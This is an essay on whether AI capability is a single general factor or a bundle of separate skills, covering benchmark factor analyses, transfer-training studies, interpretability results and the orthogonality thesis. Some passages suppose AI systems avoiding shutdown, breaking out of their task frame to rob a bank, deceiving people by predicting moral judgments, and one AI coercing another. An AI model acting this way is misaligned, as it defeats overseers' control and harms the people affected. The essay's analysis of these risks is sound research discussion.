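Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes different work. Customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them, and the scores still rise together.

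The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and soon beat specialized programs at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for individually.

Epoch ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half of the variance in scores, which is similar to the share g explains in human test scores. It is well below the figures from the other studies of AI, probably because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied, and include games, video and computer use as well as exam questions.

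The second component gave positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job over many steps, and negative weights to vision and very hard math. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant, and Epoch had filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, which could exaggerate such a pattern.

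Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at math as a side effect. The difference has persisted. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads in math and Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering. But the two models are close in both areas, which would happen in a fully contingent world only if rival companies divided their effort in similar ways. They may well do so, because they sell to the same customers.

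If the world is deep, money spent on one skill also improves others, but if it is contingent, developers have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, and progress stays broad only as long as they keep investing. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has prepared them for and seeing whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. Training a model on one skill and measuring what happens to the rest would be a more direct test.

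### One axis or four?

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay critical of such scales, gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model 1 unit below it scores 27%. Epoch finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the known scores.

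The index's units are a convention. GPT-5 originally scored 2.7 and now scores 150 because Epoch changed the scale. The essay's deeper objection is that equal gaps on the index may not be equal gaps in ability, since the gaps on the index depend on the assumed shape of the curve and on which benchmarks people happen to design. Small differences in score are also unstable. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166, presumably because Epoch refits the index as new results come in.

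The formula has a bigger problem when humans are placed on the same scale. Ordinary people get almost everything right on VPCT, a visual reasoning test on which many models do poorly. On GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people from other fields score about 22%, which is worse than guessing, and many models do far better. No value of C for humans can reproduce both results, because under the formula a higher C means a higher score on every benchmark.

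In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch published a version with four axes. It gives every test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and lets each benchmark weight them differently:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The weights a₁ to a₄ are all positive, d is the difficulty, and c is the score a test-taker would get by guessing. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "Legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). In late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on the science axis, about level with skilled generalists on the agentic axis, and behind human experts on fluid intelligence. The science result is partly due to the tests favoring broad knowledge. Chemists with PhDs got only 43% on one chemistry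 benchmark because it covers far more of the field than one person can remember.

Four axes predicted the scores much better than one. For scores left out of the fitting, the total log-probability was about 1,000 higher with four axes than with one, with a standard error of 33. Three axes were enough for most of that gain. Humans supplied only a few dozen of the scores, so the improvement probably comes mainly from differences among the AI models.

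The evidence against a single axis is good, but there isn't much reason to believe in these particular four. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, or about six per test-taker, and repeated runs on the same data produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers added the assumptions that human experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

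Because the formula adds skills together, it also lets strong skills offset weak ones. Suppose a task depends equally on two skills, with no guessing and a difficulty of zero. A system with skill levels of 3 and −1 scores 88%, the same as a system with levels of 1 and 1, because both total 2. The researchers also tried a version that requires every skill at once, by multiplying a separate curve for each. In that version, the first system would score 26% and the second 53%.

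The fitting procedure for that version never converged on a stable answer, probably because a low score could come from a weakness in any one of four skills, and six scores per test-taker are not enough to tell which. A compromise between adding and multiplying converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. The additive version may just be the one that such sparse data can support, so real tasks could still have bottlenecks like those in process overlap theory.

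### How uneven are the best models?

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and then solved nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Very few people could do either. Meanwhile, Epoch AI has been testing models on the work of its own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks. Hong and colleagues report that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to human work.

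Hong found that none of the newer models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the two have nearly the same score on Epoch's index. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives several reasons to expect this unevenness to last. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and gets rewards for success, works best where a computer can check the answer. That favors math and code over business strategy, where the results may take years to arrive. Some jobs also depend on context that is harder to give a model. A model can read an entire codebase, but someone who manages grants at a university has to know which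 guidance is out of date and whom to call about an exception. In some settings, such as military ones, adversaries try to make the system fail. Other work is physical. Toner's husband, for example, is a chemist who builds parts for his research, finds that they don't quite work, and builds different ones.

The first two reasons fit the contrast between the mathematics and Epoch's tasks fairly well. Others can usually check a finished proof, and a proof needs to succeed only once. There is no such test for whether a research plan is good. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and mainly argues that the order in which abilities arrive will matter a great deal.

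People who expect the gaps to close also have evidence. Abstract puzzles used to be the standard example of tasks that people find easy and models find hard. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra solved 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than the human baseline, although Astra's score on this benchmark depended heavily on the software around it. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models also went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty.

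Human ability is more or less fixed, so if AI keeps improving, even its weakest skills could end up above ours. Mollick doubts this argument in *The Shape of AI*, noting that language models don't permanently learn from new tasks and that this may be hard to fix. A small weakness can also hold up a whole job. In one study, an AI system took two days to reproduce 12 medical reviews that would normally take about 12 years of work, but people still had to email authors for unpublished data.

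Companies look for such obstacles, and progress can be sudden when they remove one. Better image generation, for example, quickly led to much better slide decks. We would expect this in a contingent world, where weaknesses disappear when somebody decides to work on them. It could also happen in a deep world if the missing piece were something many tasks share. By November 2026, Mollick was calling Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence.

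Part of the jaggedness comes from comparing models with people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the concept "inherently anthropocentric". They propose measuring how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average on each task, and defining jaggedness as the spread of those numbers. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as humans would have no jaggedness.

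They illustrate this with one math test and one set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in math and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, for a jaggedness of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both, but much more on the puzzles, and its jaggedness fell to 0.91. Two tasks can't establish a trend. The index also caps each result, for example at three standard deviations, so a model that passed the cap on every task would have a jaggedness of zero even if it were barely past it in one skill and far past it in another. This limitation will matter more as models improve.

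An alien with its own tests might find human skills more jagged than the models' skills. To assess risk, though, we usually need to compare models with people, because people would have to notice what a system is doing and stop it.

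## Do AI systems reuse one set of skills or learn many separate ones?

Correlated scores could come from a single general ability or from many separate skills, so we need experiments on individual models to tell which. Researchers can train a model on one kind of task and see how its scores on other tasks change. They can also alter the activity of particular neurons, the small units whose outputs combine to produce an answer, and see which answers change.

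Gains on tasks the model was not trained on would suggest a shared ability, but scores can also rise for other reasons. The model may have learned to format its answers as the test requires, or started using a skill it already had.

### Training on math and testing everything else

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well in math did not carry their gains over to other subjects. In a controlled experiment, the researchers then trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

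Both methods worked well for math. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, the score rose from 13% to 52% with imitation and to 55.7% with reinforcement learning. On a coding test, however, imitation lowered the score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%. On a test of following instructions, imitation lowered the score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it nearly unchanged at 70%. The two copies gained nearly the same amount in math, so we can't predict from that gain alone how a model's other skills will change. Reinforcement learning also changed the model less. The words whose use it shifted most were logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation shifted many words unrelated to the task.

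The biggest gain outside math was on ACPBench, a test of reasoning about plans, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same model before reinforcement learning. Most of the 55-point gain therefore probably came from how the first team ran the test. For example, their scorer may have failed to recognize the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning.

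Cheng, Huang and colleagues used the earlier team's math problems to train both Qwen and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. These are some of the scores before and after reinforcement learning on math, in percent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
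| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, and Gemma did the reverse. One general ability can't rise and fall at the same time, so at least some of these changes must involve something more specific. A believer in general ability could reply that changes of habit, such as writing longer answers, hid a small general gain. Gemma also improved by only 2.5 points in competition math, so there was little improvement that could spread to other skills.

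A larger, newer model gave a more favorable result. *ROSS* (2026) describes a method in which a model relearns from its own earlier attempts. After training this way on math problems only, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved on every coding and instruction-following test the researchers ran. When it trained only on coding problems instead, its math stayed about level, with one competition score falling by 1.8 points and two others rising by 1.6 and 2.7.

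### Some skills transfer much more than others

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on one of four subjects at a time and tested it on all four. The logic problems were about an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

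| Trained on | Math | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved math almost as much as training on math did. But training on math hardly improved logic, as it should have if both kinds of training strengthened reasoning in general. The researchers suspect that the model had already seen so much math in its original training that reinforcement learning on nearly anything would bring it out. The science column needs even more caution, because the model started at about 10% on a test where guessing would score 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on math or logic, it still scored below 25%.

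*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models got better at math, coding and science after training on other subjects, but for logic, reading tables and predicting what a program will do, they mostly improved only after training on those tasks. Within math, training on other subjects raised scores on easier tests much more than on the AIME. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six subjects, and it scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver fills in a grid from clues. Three models built from the same base, but trained mainly on math or science, scored 1% or less.

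The boundaries between subjects may not be stable, though. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, worked with still smaller models and found that training on tables raised scores at predicting programs by 14.6 points. Training on math, the subject developers rely on most, raised them by only 5. To explain such differences, they look at how one step of training on task A changes the error on task B:

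new error on B ≈ old error on B − η (g_A · g_B)

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients, the directions in parameter space that increase the error on tasks A and B fastest, and η is the step size. Training on A moves the network's parameters against g_A. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and B improves too. If they are at right angles, B stays the same, and if they point in opposite directions, B gets worse. Skills can therefore overlap to different degrees, and the overlap can change during training.

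The formula also allows for interference, which Yang, Wang and colleagues observed. Their model scored 38.3% in science after training on science alone, but its score fell to 25.4% when they then trained it on math. When they trained it on math first and then science, it scored 40.8% in science. Fully separate modules would not interfere like this.

Games provide some of the best evidence for broad transfer. In *SPADE* (2026), an AI designer invents games, written as runnable programs, for a reasoning agent to practice on. The agent got better at science, coding and step-by-step procedures, and its competition math held steady. *Player-1* (2026) reports that practice in 16 synthetic environments raised a model's success rate on MineDojo, a set of Minecraft tasks, from 10.5% to 38.3%. *Stratagem* (2026) compares practice at one game with practice at several, and practice at several gave the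 best result on six of nine benchmarks. One of the larger gains was 6.7 points on the AIME, which is only two more correct answers out of 30.

How well training on one task transfers to another still depends heavily on how similar the tasks are. When SPADE's designer produced tool-use tasks instead of games, the largest model gained most on the benchmark most like those tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models that learned six social tasks, two of which involved haggling over a price. Training on one haggling task, Marketplace, raised the score on the other from 0.318 to 0.502. Its average effect on all five other tasks was about zero, so its average effect on the four without haggling must have been slightly negative.

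### New skills or better use of old ones?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that much of this transfer, and much of the forgetting, comes from changes in which strategy a model chooses. They split the model's work into choosing a strategy *z* for a problem *x* and then carrying it out:

P(success on *x*) = Σ P(choose *z*, given *x*) × P(correct answer, given *x* and *z*)

The sum includes every strategy that can solve the problem. Suppose a coding problem requires strategy A, which the model chooses 30% of the time and which works 80% of the time when chosen. The success rate is 24%. If training on math teaches the model to choose A 90% of the time, the success rate triples to 72%, although the model is no better at carrying out A. Now suppose a tool-use problem requires strategy B, which the model chose the other 70% of the time before the training and which also works 80% of the time.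 The model now chooses B only 10% of the time, so its success rate on that problem falls from 56% to 8%.

The researchers found that Qwen used fewer strategies per question after training, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in any of the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies could be new, but 16 attempts may be too few to show everything the untrained model could do.

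Each model also got 1,024 tries at every problem. The untrained model solved 90% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once and the trained one 83%, even though the trained model was about twice as likely to succeed on a single try. Here, training seems to have made the model better at using skills it already had. On a puzzle called BoxNet, however, training raised the share of problems the model solved at least once from 34% to 51%. This doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy, because training may have made a very rare one common enough to show up.

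A model can also have a good strategy and fail to use it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model short programs that transform strings of digits and asked which inputs would produce a given output. Suppose the program replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 32. The first digit must have been 3 or 8 and the second 2 or 7, so working backward quickly gives all four answers. Trying every string from 00 to 99 also works, but becomes impractical for long strings.

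After reinforcement learning, the model was right about 90% of the time on programs it had not seen, and it worked backward in 85% of cases. But when the programs also changed the length of the string, its accuracy fell to 6%. It usually resorted to guessing whole strings, often until it ran out of space. Pang and Wang then trained another copy on a set of problems, half of which had only one correct answer. These problems were less like the harder tests, which ask for several answers, but the new copy worked backward almost twice as often on those tests and did much better. In this case, the general part of the skill was knowing when to work backward, and the model learned that only from a suitable mix of problems.

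### Inside the network

Researchers can find out which parts of a network do a job by running it on two problems, copying one part's activity from the second run into the first, and checking whether the answer changes. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* with Llama 3 8B, an old Meta model, and a few others. Given "226 − 68 =", the model combined the effects of separate neurons rather than subtracting column by column as children learn to do. One neuron became active for any subtraction with an answer between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons responded to other patterns, such as particular remainders or digits. Each pattern fits many numbers, but together they favor 158.

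Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and it is probably the best-known evidence that a skill which looks unified from outside can consist of many small rules. About 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get the answers right. For each of the four operations, roughly 45% of the important neurons were important for that operation only. The rest also served at least one other operation, so even in this case the separation was partial. The study covers only answers that the model gives in one step, but current models can instead write out a long calculation or run a program.

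Later work found more structure in how language models do arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, which is closer to a real procedure. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found that the models used a small core of the same neurons for all three. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. That figure probably overstates the shared neurons' role in the calculation, because they are in later layers and their activity may simply carry the finished answer. The overlap is still good evidence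 that the models do not learn arithmetic separately for each format.

Sharing can also be less direct. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied how Google's Gemma 4 12B represents the result of a calculation when it reads the problem as text or sees it in an image. For each format, they found a small set of directions in the network's activity that controls the answer. Using the text directions on images, or the reverse, was 53% as effective as using each format's own directions. After a rotation and a change of scale, the swapped directions were 91% as effective.

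The two representations are therefore like maps of the same city, printed at different angles and sizes. Common measures of similarity ignore rotation, so they would have given these maps the same score as two identical ones. The experiment shows that the model lays out numbers in the same way for text and images, but not that it uses the same neurons for arithmetic on both, since a network might learn the same layout twice.

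Researchers at Anthropic found similar evidence across languages in 2025, when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used the same internal features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite in all three languages, and separate parts to produce the word in the right language. It shared more of its features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that sharing may grow with size.

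In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn in discrete units, which is the fullest theory on the side of separate skills. In their theory, a network either has a unit or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed units first. If the frequency with which the *k*-th unit is needed falls off as 1/*k*^(α+1), where α is a positive constant, then the error that remains after *n* units shrinks roughly as 1/*n*^α. Smooth overall progress could thus be the sum of many small, separate gains. The theory works for toy problems that Michaud and colleagues assembled from separate subtasks. It is much harder to test in a language model, because nobody knows in advance what the units are. A unit could also be very general, such as a way of representing numbers, in which case the theory would be compatible with a lot of sharing between tasks.

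### A general learner with specialized skills

A general training method can produce a system that is not general. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but its developers trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. Similarly, the method that adjusts a language model's parameters works for French, chemistry and code, but the trained model could contain one ability, thousands of small rules, or a mixture.

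Language models complicate this distinction because a trained network can still learn. If a prompt contains a few examples of an unfamiliar task, a model can often continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described one mechanism behind it, a circuit that finds earlier appearances of the current word and predicts the word that followed. If a story has mentioned "Captain Varnholt" and the word "Captain" appears again, the circuit makes "Varnholt" more likely. The circuit is very general, since it works for any name in any story. But what a model learns in this way is not stored in its parameters, and how well it learns from a prompt still depends on skills it acquired in training.

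So the most plausible view is that general parts, such as in-context learning and shared representations, support many specialized routines. We don't know how much of each the best systems of late 2026 have. The training experiments described here mostly used models with between 1.7 and 35 billion parameters, probably much smaller than GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Larger models may transfer more, and the results on languages and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen are weak evidence that they do. But both Cheng, Hao and colleagues and Yang, Liu and colleagues found that training on a mixture of subjects matched or beat training on any one of them. The broad ability of the best systems could therefore come mostly from broad training, as in Epoch AI's contingent world.

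In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan treat the transfer of skills between tasks as a test of their disagreement about the pace of AI. Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects AI agents to need slow practice in real organizations, and says that strong generalization from games to open-ended tasks would count against this view. Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, worries that companies could build a very general system almost entirely from simulations and their own internal use. Cotra most wants to know how well such training carries over to making money, surviving "in the wild" and avoiding shutdown, but notes that this is hard for outsiders to measure. The same is true of Epoch AI's proposed test on unusual tasks. A developer could measure transfer by leaving one kind of task out of training altogether and then testing the finished model on it.

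## Does the orthogonality thesis need a single scale of intelligence?

If today's AI systems mix general parts with many specialized routines, it is hard to say what their "level of intelligence" is. The orthogonality thesis seems to need such a level. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The thesis is that an agent could in principle exist at almost any point on this graph. For example, a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating digits of pi.

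The graph is only a metaphor, since goals have no natural order. For example, there is no basis for placing counting sand above or below calculating pi. Treating intelligence as a bundle of separate skills raises the same problem for the intelligence axis.

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions would bring about a given result, and it doesn't include judging whether the result is worth having. Bostrom illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about pain normally but is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom takes no side because the man could still be an excellent planner.

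Even this narrow definition probably covers several skills. For example, Qwen got better at planning but worse at using tools after training in math. Bostrom allows for this when he says, in a parenthesis, that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain".

### The thesis without levels

If we replace levels of intelligence with skill profiles, the thesis becomes that an agent could combine almost any skill profile with almost any final goal. To test this, we take one profile and one goal at a time and ask whether anything rules out the pair. This doesn't require ranking agents by intelligence, so it doesn't matter that any single scale would weight the skills arbitrarily.

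The profile version of the thesis is stronger than the original. If every profile can go with a certain goal, then so can every level, whatever formula turns profiles into levels. The reverse doesn't follow. Systems A and B in the earlier table both average 6.00, but A scores 3 at understanding requests and B scores 5. Suppose that any system scoring 5 or more on that skill would come to care about people. Then B could not be indifferent to people, and the profile version would fail. The original thesis would still hold at level 6, because A could be indifferent.

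Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives an argument for the orthogonality thesis that also applies if intelligence is a profile of separate skills. Suppose we had an "oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. We could attach it to a human-level AI with some goal G. That AI would ask the oracle about each of its options and choose the one that best achieves G, so the combined system would pursue G with the oracle's foresight. Anyone who denies this has to believe that only agents with certain goals can predict well.

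The argument also works for an oracle with uneven skills. If the oracle predicts chemical reactions well and elections badly, the combined system will be good at chemistry and bad at politics. It could still have winning elections as its final goal, but it would pursue that goal badly.

### Goals that need particular skills

Armstrong concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". For example, an agent that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and some goals are too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time. Bostrom makes a similar exception for very unintelligent systems, which may not have enough memory for complex motivations.

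On a single scale, complexity is mostly a problem for weak minds. With profiles, a system can be very strong overall and still lack the one skill that a goal requires. A machine could prove theorems better than any human but have no model of people, in which case it couldn't aim to make people happy, because nothing in it would represent people or happiness. We can write the condition as

sᵢ ≥ rᵢ(G) for every skill *i* that goal G requires

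where sᵢ is the agent's level on the skill and rᵢ(G) is the minimum that the goal demands. Counting sand requires some perception and arithmetic. Relieving loneliness requires an understanding of other minds.

Agents can partly get around this condition. A patient can aim to follow a doctor's advice without understanding medicine, and an AI could aim to do whatever certain people would approve of. It would still need enough skill to recognize those people and their approval.

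The condition matters for safety because the goals that developers want an AI to have tend to need more skills than the goals they fear. Bostrom expects it to be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with humanlike values. If a system's planning improved faster than its understanding of people, it could become dangerous before it could hold the goal its developers intended. Language models may avoid this particular problem, since they learn a great deal about people from text before anyone trains them to carry out long plans, although a system can represent a goal without having it.

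A commenter in the forum discussion *General purpose intelligence* suggests replacing orthogonality with "Upscalability", which says that if an agent with goal G is possible, so is a much more intelligent agent with goal G. In terms of profiles, we start with an agent that meets the goal's requirements and raise some of its skills without lowering any. Comparing the two agents requires only the partial ordering of profiles rather than a single scale. Upscalability could fail if gaining a skill changed the agent's goal.

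Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that an agent's goals may well change as it learns. An agent states its goals using an ontology, its inventory of what exists, and it revises that ontology as it learns. An agent that wants paperclips but comes to think in terms of particles or fields would have to decide which arrangements of them count as paperclips. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general way to translate old goals into new terms. But old concepts can survive alongside new ones, as when physicists still care about their children after learning that children are made of particles.

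### Could moral understanding change what an agent wants?

Some skills might come with motivation. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who really understands that an act is right will have some motivation to do it. If this view is correct, agents with enough moral understanding could not have just any final goal. Their motivation to act rightly might eventually lead them to give up a goal like counting sand.

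The standard reply comes from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Someone may know that a factory is poisoning a river and do nothing, because they don't care about the river. On this view, an AI could know everything about suffering and have no wish to reduce it.

Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate action by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral motivation, or it might be highly intelligent without holding such beliefs. A machine might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. Finally, even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an excellent planner might lack "some other faculty" needed to grasp them.

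That last reply is easier to defend if the bundle view is right, because if mental skills are partly separate, moral understanding may lag far behind planning or never develop. If a single general capacity produced all mental skills, superhuman planning would probably come with superhuman moral understanding, and internalists could expect good motives to follow.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström lists what would have to be true for intelligence to guarantee that an AI is moral. Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that does must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if all three are true, a moral AI might still endanger people.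 If morality required as much pleasure as possible, for example, the AI might replace humans with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

If intelligence is a bundle of skills, "sufficiently intelligent" has to mean sufficiently good at moral understanding, which is easy to confuse with skill at predicting moral judgments. A system may predict very accurately what people will call wrong without seeing that anything is wrong. Internalists can say that only real moral understanding motivates. But a system could deceive or persuade people with only the ability to predict their judgments.

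### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. They reconstruct it like this:

1. People may realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

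They think that the first premise is plausible if "intelligence" means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second if it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use different meanings. Using one meaning throughout would fix this, but they argue that it would make one of the premises doubtful.

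If both premises are about general intelligence, it is no longer clear that a machine that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain could have just any goal. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop. Such a machine should be able to do the same.

Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo was skilled at Go but threatened nobody, because it had no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to step outside its frame, the range of things it treats as relevant, and take into account, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and a general, who may decide to lose a battle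 to win the war.

In the standard story, the Go program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that winning by better play would be more honorable. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can think beyond the game would not also ask whether winning at Go is important.

A related criticism is that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses "intelligence" in three senses. When Bostrom discusses how quickly a machine could improve itself, he treats intelligence as a single measurable quantity. When he discusses abilities such as hacking and social manipulation, he treats it as the ability to do nearly everything human minds can do. When he defends orthogonality, he treats it as skill at means-ends reasoning. Critics add that a machine with all human abilities could ponder moral dilemmas and examine its own desires, so they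 think it very unlikely to stay devoted to making paperclips.

Someone who accepts the bundle view has to give up the sense of "intelligence" as a single quantity. The same machine could meet the other two senses, since one sets a requirement for its whole profile of skills and the other for part of that profile. But anyone arguing that such a machine is a risk still has to show that the skills that make it dangerous don't also prevent it from having a harmful goal.

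### Häggström's reply

Häggström answers that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent machine could think about ethics, but it would not necessarily accept a moral claim, because greater intelligence also makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

Whether a clever Go machine accepts that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false when the killing leaves the number of wins unchanged, and the machine will reject it. If it means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine may accept the claim without being motivated by it.

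Häggström also explains why such a machine would rarely change its final goal after thinking about it. Suppose an AI devoted to making paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would switch if, for example, a more powerful AI promised 10¹⁷ paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy its paperclips if it refused, because switching would then lead to more paperclips.

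The orthogonality thesis doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Häggström says in a footnote that intelligence is "a multidimensional phenomenon", and that increasing it means raising at least one dimension without lowering any other. By that definition, one agent is more intelligent than another only if it is higher on at least one dimension and lower on none.

Müller and Cannon are right that a program would need more than skill at Go to rob a bank, and that the phrase "instrumental intelligence" hides how much more. The program would have to understand banks, locks and people. But their dilemma works only if an agent that can find means outside the board will also tend to revise its final goal. If these are separate skills or tendencies, a system could have one without the other, depending on how people built and trained it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) similarly distinguishes pursuing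 a goal well from asking whether it deserves pursuit. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us whether real systems will do one without the other.

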